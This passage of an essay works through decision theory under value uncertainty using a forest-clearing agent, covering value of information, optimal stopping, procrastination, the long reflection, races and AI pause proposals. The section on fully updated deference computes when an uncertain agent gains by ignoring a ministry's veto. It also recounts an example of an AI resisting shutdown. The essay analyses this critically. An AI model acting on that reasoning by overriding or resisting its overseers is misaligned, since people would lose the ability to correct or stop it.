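| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

The *expected choiceworthiness* of an option is the average of its values under the rival theories, weighted by the probability of each theory. By this measure Rita should gamble, which scores 36, and asking is the worst option, at 31. Gambling would still beat asking if the weights changed, because both rules rank it higher. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only agents that are certain to keep maximising expected utility, because Rita might learn that she shouldn't.

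Russell's repair is to apply each theory only to the cases in which it is correct. On this view, Rita has no reason to care what ordinary expected utility implies about situations in which it is false. If ordinary expected utility is correct, asking leads her to gamble, which is worth 48 by that theory. If the risk-averse rule is correct, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average, which Russell calls *expected conditional choiceworthiness*, is 40, so she should ask.

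The earlier forest calculations rely on this repair. Without it, the agent would use each interpretation to value outcomes even in cases where the other is right. An agent that asks and then acts on the answer has an 80% chance of clearing the forest. This is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the biomass interpretation alone and 0.8 × (−30) = −24 under the species interpretation alone. The weighted average is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 24 = 1.6, less than the 2 from clearing at once. An agent without the repair would therefore turn down free and perfect evidence about which interpretation is right.

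The repair has a drawback, because Russell proves that if risk aversion might be rational, always valuing information about norms is inconsistent with always valuing information about ordinary facts. In the example, Rico is unsure between the same two rules and can take 23 for certain or accept a gamble. If ordinary expected utility is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse rule is correct, the gamble depends on two coins: it pays 96 on two heads, 0 on heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. Under the risk-averse rule, the gamble is worth 22, less than the certain 23, so Rico should refuse.

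But suppose Rico could see how the first coin landed before deciding. Under the risk-averse rule, the gamble is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24 after heads and 32 after tails, and Rico would accept it in either case. Looking therefore leads to the same result as accepting the gamble without looking, which Rico now thinks is a mistake, so it is better not to look.

Russell calls the conflict puzzling and doesn't know which principle to give up. The conflict doesn't arise for a forest agent that is certain it should maximise expected value and is unsure only about what is valuable. It could arise for an agent that also suspects it should give extra weight to the worst result, which is one of the reasons people offer for keeping the forest.

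### When learning ends

If an agent holds back only because it may still learn something, it has no reason to hold back once it has finished learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a reference article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises this as an objection to a proposal for controlling artificial agents. Under the proposal, the agent is unsure of its goal and believes that people know more about that goal than it does. If they try to switch it off, it should take the attempt as a sign that it was about to make a mistake, and allow the shutdown.

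In the forest example, suppose the ministry can veto the clearing and judges correctly 90% of the time. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in the biomass interpretation expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 from submitting to the veto, compared with 2 from clearing without permission. But once its credence rises above 27/28, or about 0.96, the agent does better by ignoring the veto. If it is certain of the biomass interpretation, it expects 10 from clearing and only 9 from submitting, because the ministry might wrongly say no.

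An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist even earlier. If it can learn the right interpretation for certain by observing the ministry, then keeping control while it learns and acting on its own afterwards is worth 8, compared with 6.6 for submitting now. If it could never become more reliable than the ministry, it would gain nothing by keeping control.

Permanent uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent's credence is stuck at 0.8 and no more evidence will come from the ministry or anyone else, the agent will take the action with the highest expected value.

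This would be harmless if the agent always reached the right conclusion. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example in which it doesn't. An AI wrongly believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and it is unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, they point out that it might otherwise choose the wrong colour. The AI asks them for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

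The essay also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who favours building AI that is unsure of human preferences. Russell argued that giving a machine a method for finding out what people want is real progress over writing down the answer, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would be much simpler than a full list of human preferences, but argued that a machine with a slightly wrong method would learn the wrong goal and then have no reason to let anyone stop it. Russell maintained that the machine would still let people switch it off, because it starts with weak beliefs about what they want and becomes more certain only gradually.

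If the right interpretation is among those the agent considers, and the agent weighs its evidence properly, then once it is almost certain it will seldom be wrong when it overrides the ministry. But suppose the instruction was really about the water supply of a nearby town, which the agent has never considered. It has reached a credence of 0.999 in the biomass interpretation when the ministry objects to the clearing. Since it thinks the ministry is right 90% of the time, the objection lowers its credence only to about 0.991, and it clears the forest. An agent that had kept some credence for interpretations it hadn't thought of could have taken the objection as a sign that one of them was right. It would have had to keep that credence even while all its other evidence pointed to biomass.

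## When to stop deliberating and act

An agent that stops learning too early may act on an interpretation that the next piece of evidence would have overturned, but if it never stops, it gives up everything it could have gained by acting. Decision theorists call the choice of when to stop an *optimal stopping* problem. After each step, the agent should keep learning as long as the expected improvement in its choice is greater than what it loses by acting later.

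How confident the forest agent should be before acting therefore depends on what it still expects to learn. In the earlier calculations, it needed a credence above 0.75 in the biomass interpretation if it had nothing left to learn, and above about 0.97 if it would learn the truth a year later (with a discount factor of 0.9).

Most evidence is informative but fallible. Suppose the agent can get a new report every year, each report names the right interpretation with probability 0.8, and the reports make their mistakes independently. A report that names biomass then multiplies the odds in favour of biomass by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a report that names species divides them by 4. If the reports are free, the agent should clear the forest once its credence in biomass reaches about 0.94. This is lower than the threshold of 0.97 that applies when a year's delay reveals the truth, because the delay now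 gives the agent only a fallible report.

The agent's choice between clearing and keeping changes at odds of 3:1. A single report can move the odds past that threshold only if they start between 3:4 and 12:1 (a credence between about 0.43 and 0.92). The agent's credence starts at 0.8, so the first report could change its choice.

### Wald's two boundaries

The standard method for such problems dates from the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how a question raised in the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University led Abraham Wald to develop *sequential analysis*. In an ordinary test, the number of observations is fixed beforehand, whereas in Wald's test the statistician calculates a likelihood ratio after each one. The ratio is the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis, divided by their probability under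 the other. The statistician accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio reaches an upper boundary and the second if it falls to a lower boundary. Otherwise, the statistician makes another observation.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. In many cases, it needs at least 50% fewer observations on average than a test of fixed length, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Sequential probability ratio test*.

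The forest agent needs both boundaries if it has to pay for its reports. Suppose each one costs 0.5 when the agent orders it and arrives a year later. Working out the best policy for each possible balance of reports gives these values:

| Biomass reports minus species reports | Credence in biomass | Clear now | Order another report | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.94 | 7.65 | 6.94 | Clear |
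| 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 4.64 | Order |
| −1 | 0.50 | −10 | 1.59 | Order |
| −2 | 0.20 | −22 | −0.04 | Keep for good (0) |

The agent begins in the second row. If the first report is a biomass report, the agent clears the forest. If species reports ever outnumber biomass reports by two, it stops ordering reports and keeps the forest. On average it orders about 1.6 reports.

If the species interpretation is right, this policy still clears the forest 24% of the time. The agent thinks that interpretation has only a one in five chance of being right, so the overall chance of wrongly clearing is just under 5%. If the loss under the species interpretation were 60 instead of 30, the agent would wait until biomass reports led by two, and the 24% would fall to about 6%.

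If the reports were free, the lower boundary would disappear. The agent keeps the forest while it waits, so it would lose nothing by continuing to listen, even at a credence of 0.01. It would need a stopping point only for the irreversible choice.

The assumption that the reports' mistakes are independent matters a great deal here. If every report relied on the same misleading minutes, the second would add nothing to the first, and the agent would become confident much too quickly by treating them as independent.

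### Why one step ahead is not far enough

Thinking takes time and effort too, so an agent can treat a calculation the same way as a report. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation* in work from around 1990. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing. The agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

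This is hard to calculate because "continuing in the best way" requires the agent to consider every sequence of later computations. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) points out that an agent using this shortcut tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision.

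Suppose the forest agent had started with a credence of 0.4 in biomass. One report naming biomass would raise this to 0.73, still below the 0.75 needed to justify clearing, so the agent would keep the forest whatever the report concluded. A single report would therefore lower the agent's expected value by 0.5. But two biomass reports in a row would raise the credence to 0.91, and clearing would then be worth 6.57. An agent that plans for this possibility expects a net gain of 0.91 from requesting the first report, while an agent that looks only one step ahead stops deliberating at once and keeps the forest.

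The one-step rule can stop deliberation too early but not too late. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best policy does too. They also showed that an agent can trust the rule's recommendation to stop when the rule would also recommend stopping in every situation that further computation could lead to.

On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Without discounting, perfect information is worth 6 to the forest agent and each report costs 0.5, so the agent should expect to order at most twelve reports.

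This limit applies to the average, and an unlucky agent can exceed it. If reports alternate between species and biomass, the agent's credence returns to 0.8 after every pair. After twelve such reports the agent has paid 6, as much as perfect information was worth at the start. It should still order a thirteenth, because it can't recover what it has spent and its prospects are the same as on the first day. An agent can therefore be right to spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, although such a run has a probability of only about 1 in 60,000.

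Some problems have a firm limit on how much deliberation is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option with a known success rate of λ and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If a success is worth 1 and each simulated trial subtracts *c* from the payoff, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 trials. With λ at one half and *c* at 0.01, that is 22 trials. Each trial shifts the estimate less as results accumulate, whereas each of the forest agent's reports changes the odds by the same factor of four.

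### When waiting always looks better

These calculations have a stopping point because the losses from waiting eventually exceed the gains. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock in which this never happens. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then spoils, but EverBetter wine keeps improving forever. Its owner always has a reason to wait, since the wine will be better the next day. But an owner who follows this reasoning never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any date.

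Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) gives a more realistic version. A donor sets up a trust whose money will go to fighting famine and poverty once somebody ends the trust, and the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. The trust can therefore do more good each year the trustees wait, but if they always wait, it never does any.

The forest agent could also delay forever, even if it were certain of the biomass interpretation. Suppose better seedlings raise the gain from replanting by 12% a year. Replanting is worth 10 now, and next year it will be worth 11.2, or 10.08 after discounting, so the agent waits. It never replants because it faces the same comparison every year.

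In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a harsher case. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two future days in Heaven for one day in Hell. He accepts, and God repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell. Each bargain is good on its own, but Donald accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. His first mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

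Correcting that mistake doesn't always help. In their example of Satan's apple, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, and she wants to stay even more than she wants apple. She is better off with any given piece than without it, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes every piece for this reason, she has to leave the Garden.

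Discounting would get the forest agent to act if it more than offset the growth in the gain from planting. If the gain grew by 10% a year instead of 12%, next year's 11 would be worth 9.9 today, less than the 10 available now, so the agent would plant at once. With this discount factor of 0.9, waiting is better only if the gain grows by more than about 11.1% a year, since 1/0.9 is about 1.111. However, the discount rate should reflect a real loss from waiting. If the agent picks a high rate just to force itself to act, it will also undervalue future gains that are worth waiting for.

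A deadline that the agent cannot move keeps it from waiting forever, whatever the rate of growth. If the agent's permit to replant expires in fifty years, it waits until the last year to replant and gets about 14.9 in present value. There is no best deadline, since fifty-one years would beat fifty, but any deadline is better than never planting.

Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about plans. Eve does well if she can bind herself to take a million pieces and no more, but if she only intends to stop there, she will find after the millionth that one more piece is still an improvement. Binding also has to be extremely reliable. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. They conclude that an agent who can't bind itself may be perfectly rational and still end up ruined.

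The agent could also settle for a result that is good enough, and replant once the gain reaches, say, 15. This works only if the agent can reach the target. If a wine improves forever but never scores 100 points, an owner who waits for 100 will never drink it, while one who accepts 99 will. Any such target is somewhat arbitrary, and an agent that can raise its target on the day it reaches it has the same problem as Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that where no option is best, decision theory can only rank the options. If God offers someone any finite lifespan, asking for two years is better than asking for one, but no request is best.

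### Leaving the decision to a successor

An agent can also delay forever without expecting to gain anything by it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the *procrastination paradox* in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. In their example, an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its future self will either press it or have found a proof that it will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it is fine to do nothing. Its future self then reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

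The error arises because the agent accepts anything its successor can prove, and the successor uses the same proof system. Löb's theorem shows that a system that can prove its own proofs are always correct can prove anything, including that leaving the button alone is safe. But an agent that doesn't trust its successor's proofs can't justify even harmless changes to its own program. In this example, that limitation helps, because the agent can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

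Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One is a finite chain of trust, in which each successor uses a slightly weaker system than the one before. An agent that starts seven levels up can hand over seven times, and the last agent in the chain has to press the button itself. The other allows an endless chain but restricts trust to claims that, if false, would be refuted by some definite date. "The button will get pressed eventually" doesn't qualify, because the button could always be pressed later. But an agent that discounts the future can restate its goal in claims that do qualify, since events far enough in the future hardly affect the discounted total.

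A forestry agency could make this mistake without using formal logic. Each director leaves the choice between wood and species to the next, confident that some competent successor will settle it. The first solution would correspond to letting directors postpone the decision only a fixed number of times.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out when to stop deliberating also takes deliberation, so the agent could ask how long to spend on that, and then how long to spend on answering the new question. I. J. Good says an agent has "Type II rationality" if it deliberates for the best amount of time before acting, but his definition leaves out the work of finding that amount.

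Working out when to stop can itself take considerable computation. For the choice between an option with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate, Hay and colleagues found that the time needed to compute the best policy grows with the square of 1/*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each trial. Halving the penalty makes the computation take about four times as long.

In practice, the agent can end the regress by checking how much the next level could gain. In the forest example, ordering one report and then deciding is worth 4.18, and the best policy is worth 4.64, so a perfect stopping rule would add at most 0.46. Thinking about how long to search for that rule can gain only a fraction of the 0.46, so the agent should soon pick a rule and use it. It can also use the same table for many forests, which spreads the effort of making it.

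This answer requires some estimate of the stakes. An agent that has no idea how much it could gain from further thought can't show that the next level of deliberation is unimportant, so it has to stop at some point without a calculation to justify it.

### When has someone thought enough about values?

People trying to work out what they ultimately value have no reports whose accuracy is known, and they may not have a complete list of possible answers. Writers on the subject have suggested or implied several signs that deliberation has gone far enough.

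The forest agent's criterion is a *credence threshold*. Its advantage is that the agent can derive it from the stakes, requiring more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. But the agent needs something to be confident about. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. On this view, there is no independent fact for the idealised person to discover, so a credence can only be a forecast of how the reflection will end, and the person still has to decide which kind of reflection should count.

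Another possible sign that it is time to act is that people with different starting points reach the same conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a powerful AI. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. A forestry agency could try something similar by having a logger, an ecologist and a local resident study the question separately, and acting if they agree.

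Carlsmith doubts that convergence is guaranteed. The order in which people read books or meet friends may permanently affect what they come to value. Agreement might also have a bad cause, such as an idea that everyone who thinks for long enough gets stuck on. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy who rejects a world of happy puppies in favour of something no human could understand. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has gone mad. Still, he thinks limited agreement can be useful. Hardly any idealised version of a person would want to spend everything on eating bricks, so that person can rule it out now. The agency's three advisers might likewise agree at once that nobody should pave over the forest, while still disagreeing about wood and species.

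Some people argue that betting that reflection will converge is safe, because if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that the argument holds only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for by deferring to a procedure with an arbitrary result.

*Stability* means that further thought no longer changes the answer. It is easy to observe, but the forest example shows that it can mislead. After twelve alternating reports, the agent should keep deliberating even though its credence is exactly where it began. At a credence of 0.94, it should act, although one more report could send its credence back to 0.8. The agent should keep deliberating only if further evidence could improve the decision enough to justify the delay.

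Stability is also too easy to achieve. Carlsmith notes that someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips may sincerely approve of the brainwashing. Requiring a more thorough check restarts the regress. If ten copies of a person have to approve each step after a thousand years of thought, why not a hundred copies and a billion years? Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose, and that the choice partly creates the values it expresses. On this view, a person may consult their idealised selves as advisers and overrule them.

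A *fixed period* of reflection avoids these difficulties as long as it actually ends, but its length doesn't adjust to what people learn along the way. If the forest agent had to commit in advance to three reports, its prospects would be worth 3.42, compared with 4.64 if it could stop as soon as the evidence was good enough.

The best-known proposal for a long period of deliberation comes from Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who have argued that once humanity has made extinction and similar disasters very unlikely, it should spend a long time working out what is valuable before it starts reshaping the universe. The reference article *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this might take. Ord suggested centuries or more, a research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill perhaps a million. These estimates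 differ too much to have come from a shared calculation of the benefits and drawbacks of another century of thought. They reflect how large the task seems, but don't specify how people would recognise that they had finished.

Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson doubt that the world could wait in this way. They object that making humanity safe enough to reflect would already require large, irreversible decisions about global government, settling space and enhancing human minds, which the reflection is supposed to inform. Hanson also warns that people would get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, which would be a political version of the procrastination paradox.

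*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. If so, another century of reflection could leave people worse at judging values. The forest calculations exclude this possibility because they assume every report is equally accurate. If accuracy fell each year, the agent should stop sooner, and further reports would be worthless once accuracy reached 50%.

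More recent work pays more attention to the conditions under which people deliberate. The essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is about improving the futures in which humanity survives, alongside efforts to prevent catastrophe. A related idea is *viatopia*, a state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future without first agreeing what it would look like. Viatopia is a condition to reach and maintain rather than a fixed period of deliberation, but people would still have to settle when and how to make the major decisions.

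*Liberalism Forever* (2026) uses viatopia and the long reflection as its two test cases. It argues that people who write about the far future have neglected the classic arguments for markets and democracy, and that these arguments make bad futures look less likely and several proposed interventions look more complicated. The paper acknowledges uncertainty and says that its argument for liberalism is no reason for complacency.

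If that is right, a society may not need everyone to stop deliberating at the same time. Different groups can act on different values, observe the results and change their minds, as long as no group does something the others can't undo. A country with a hundred forests could let some districts manage theirs for wood and others manage theirs to protect species while the debate continued. A country with only one forest left would still need a rule for when to stop deliberating and act.

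## What waiting costs when others keep acting

So far the forest agent has mostly deliberated alone. The forest stayed the same while the agent read its reports, and waiting another year only made the gain smaller or more expensive. In real forests, loggers, farmers, fires and other government departments keep changing the forest while an agency decides.

Delay can harm the agent in three ways. The agent loses benefits, because land it could have replanted this year grows no new timber. Some options disappear without anyone acting, for example when seedlings die in the nursery or lightning burns the forest down. Other people can also remove options by clearing the land first. The agent can water its seedlings to keep them alive, but what other people do depends partly on what they expect the agent to do.

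### Speed and safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by developing slowly and so delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. A star could power perhaps 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so the stars could support some 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second. Part of the loss occurs because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy.

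Bostrom concluded from this that reducing risk matters more than acting quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Ten million years is only 1% of a billion, so lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This result depends on discounting the future very little. With the forest agent's discount factor of 0.9, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% would justify a delay of only about five weeks.

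Bostrom also noted an exception. On a *person-affecting* view, which is concerned with people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction is not bad because it prevents new lives. Speed then matters much more, because existing people may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to AI far more capable than people. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. In a choice between launching it now and never, launching raises life expectancy if

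(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years: if success gave people only 60 more years instead of 40, it would fall to about 33%.

"Now or never" leaves out waiting, as the first table in the forest example did. Bostrom's fuller model assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. The best delay is then

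*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
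|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless if safety work progresses very slowly, and it needn't be long if the work progresses very fast. In this model, discounting the future lengthens the best delay, but can shorten it if life after the launch would also be much better. In a version where safety work goes fastest once the system exists, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

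*Astronomical Waste* implies that launching at a risk of 19% would be a terrible mistake if ten more years could bring the risk below 7%. It differs from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly in whose lives it counts. Bostrom explains in the forum version of the latter that he left out the analysis that includes future generations, and that finding the best overall date would require considering other factors too. Someone unsure between the two views can't treat waiting as the safe choice, because deaths during the delay are an irreversible loss under both, and under the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing* they may outweigh the gain in safety.

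### A rival for the forest

In the forest example, a year's wait that reveals the right interpretation is worth 7.2, and clearing now is worth 2. Suppose there is a chance *h* that someone else clears the forest before the agent learns the truth. The rival keeps the benefits, so the agent gains nothing under the biomass interpretation and loses 30 under the species interpretation. Waiting is then worth

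(1 − *h*) × 7.2 − *h* × 0.2 × 30 = 7.2 − 13.2*h*,

which is more than 2 only if *h* is below about 0.39. Of the 13.2, the agent's lost chance to choose well accounts for 7.2 and the damage to the species for 6. Losing only its permit to clear would cost the agent less, because the forest would still be standing.

The formula assumes that the danger ends when the agent learns which interpretation is right. If rivals keep trying every year, an agent that learns the species interpretation is right may still lose the forest afterwards, and the threshold for *h* falls to one in six. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long deliberation. An agent with no rivals should wait up to thirteen years to learn the right interpretation with certainty, but one with a 10% chance of losing the forest each year until then should wait at most three.

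What the rival would do with the land also matters. If the rival would replant it just as well, and the agent doesn't mind who does the work, the rival's clearing is worth the same 2 as the agent's own. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 5.2*h*, which is never less than 2. The agent therefore has a reason to race only if the rival would do the job worse or keep the gains for itself.

Companies usually do care who gets the gains. Suppose replanted land will be worth 20 to a timber company, and planting costs 22 today but falls by 3 a year for six years. A company with exclusive rights to the land should wait the full six years and make 16, or about 8.5 after discounting. If two companies can plant and the first to do so gets the land, each does better by planting slightly before the other's chosen date. This moves the planting date earlier until it is only eight months away, when the cost will have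 fallen to 20 and the profit will be zero.

Economists call this *pre-emption*. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. In their model the slower firm can still adopt later, and the race to be first can make the first adoption so early that leading is worth no more than following. But if the advantage of going first is small enough, both firms may instead wait and adopt together at a late date. Later models, called option games, add uncertainty about the project's value, so each firm weighs what it would learn by waiting against the chance of being too late.

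The agent's third choice is to protect the forest by paying for guards, a court order or the land itself. Complete protection makes waiting worth 7.2 again. The agent should pay up to 13.2*h* for it if *h* is below 0.39 (2.64 when *h* is 0.2), and up to 5.2 if *h* is higher, because clearing the forest at once is worth 2 anyway. Partial protection is worth 2.56 if it reduces *h* from 0.5 to 0.2, but nothing if it reduces *h* from 0.8 to 0.5, because the agent should still clear the forest at once.

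### When anyone can take the step alone

Other agents can be dangerous even if they share the agent's goal. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of agents who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each acts on its own judgement, the group takes the step more often than is best, because it only takes one agent that overestimates the step's value.

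Suppose five agencies can each clear the forest, and each receives an independent report that names the right interpretation 80% of the time. A report naming biomass raises an agency's credence to 0.94, high enough to justify clearing. Ignoring delay, different rules for combining their judgements give these results:

| Who decides | Chance of clearing if biomass is right | Chance of clearing if species is right | Expected value |
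|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, with one report | 80% | 20% | 5.20 |
| Any of the five | 99.97% | 67% | 3.96 |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.03% | 2.62 |
| A majority of the five | 94% | 6% | 7.19 |

If any one of the five agencies can act alone, the group does worse than a single agency would, even though it has five times as much evidence. With a hundred agencies, the expected value would fall to about 2, which is what it would be with no evidence. Giving every agency a veto does not solve the problem, because one mistaken report would then stop a good project.

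Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone. The agencies can apply it by sharing their reports and following the majority. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the *winner's curse* in auctions, which is useful when the agencies can't communicate. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, an agency's decision to clear changes the outcome only if no other agency clears. In that case, if the other four would each have acted on a biomass report, all four must have received species reports. With one biomass report against four species reports, the credence in biomass is only about 0.06, so the agency should hold back. But if all five reason this way, nobody clears the forest whatever reports they receive, and an agency can no longer infer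 anything from the others' inaction.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the people who proposed the principle conceded the historical record doesn't support it. The forest figures support pooling evidence, which is different from deferring to the majority. If all five agencies had relied on the same expert, their vote would contain only one report's worth of evidence and have an expected value of 5.2.

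### What an agreement does to *h*

Competing agencies can also talk to each other. Suppose two agencies each want the gain of 10 for themselves, and both would suffer the loss of 30. If both wait, they learn the truth and draw lots for the right to clear, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6 to each. If one rushes while the other waits, the one that rushes expects 2 and the one that waits expects −6. If both rush, each has an even chance of getting there first and expects −2.

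Each agency should wait if the other will wait, and rush if the other will rush. An agency that is unsure should wait only if it puts the chance that the other will rush (the *h* of the example) below 2/7, or about 0.29. The agencies can therefore lose the forest just because each suspects the other will rush. A promise to wait lowers *h* only if the other side believes it. If each can check what the other is doing, both may keep the agreement out of self-interest.

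AI companies are now discussing agreements of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 the company said the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agency in the forest game could likewise say that it expects to slow or pause clearing if the other agencies verifiably do so.

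In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal gives a suspicious lab little reason to lower its estimate of *h*.

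The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which tracks how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had recommended it for comparing developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing its figures and offering to collaborate, but warned that perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models that scored about the same on the first stage but 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Labs could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,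 Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good, but weaker than other ways of slowing down and easy to game.

An agreement can also change who the remaining rivals are. Bostrom warns that a pause may move the work to covert programmes or less scrupulous developers, which could make the loss worse even if the pause lowered *h*. A leading developer that pauses alone avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause would be short, since Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months.

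### Who will hold the option later

Even if the forest survives, someone else may control it by the time the evidence arrives. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this problem for an argument about human survival. According to that argument, people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good might still want to prevent extinction, because survivors can later choose to end civilisation, while nobody can reverse extinction. The essay argues that survivors are least likely to have this choice in the worst futures, because a world whose inhabitants were able and willing to reflect together and stop would probably not have become so bad.

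The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think that reducing extinction risk is good overall but that option value adds little to the case for it. They ask whether future people could decide not to settle space if settling it would do more harm than good. People would need fairly good values to refuse for moral reasons, and people with such values would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals, which would make worse decisions than people could make now.

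The forest example shows why a successor's average reliability can be misleading. Suppose one successor makes the right choice 80% of the time under either interpretation. Leaving the decision to this successor next year is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 30) = 4.68. Another successor is in debt to a timber company and will clear the forest regardless of the evidence. It is also right 80% of the time, since the biomass interpretation has a credence of 0.8. But leaving the decision to it is worth only 1.8, because all its mistakes fall in the cases where keeping the forest matters.

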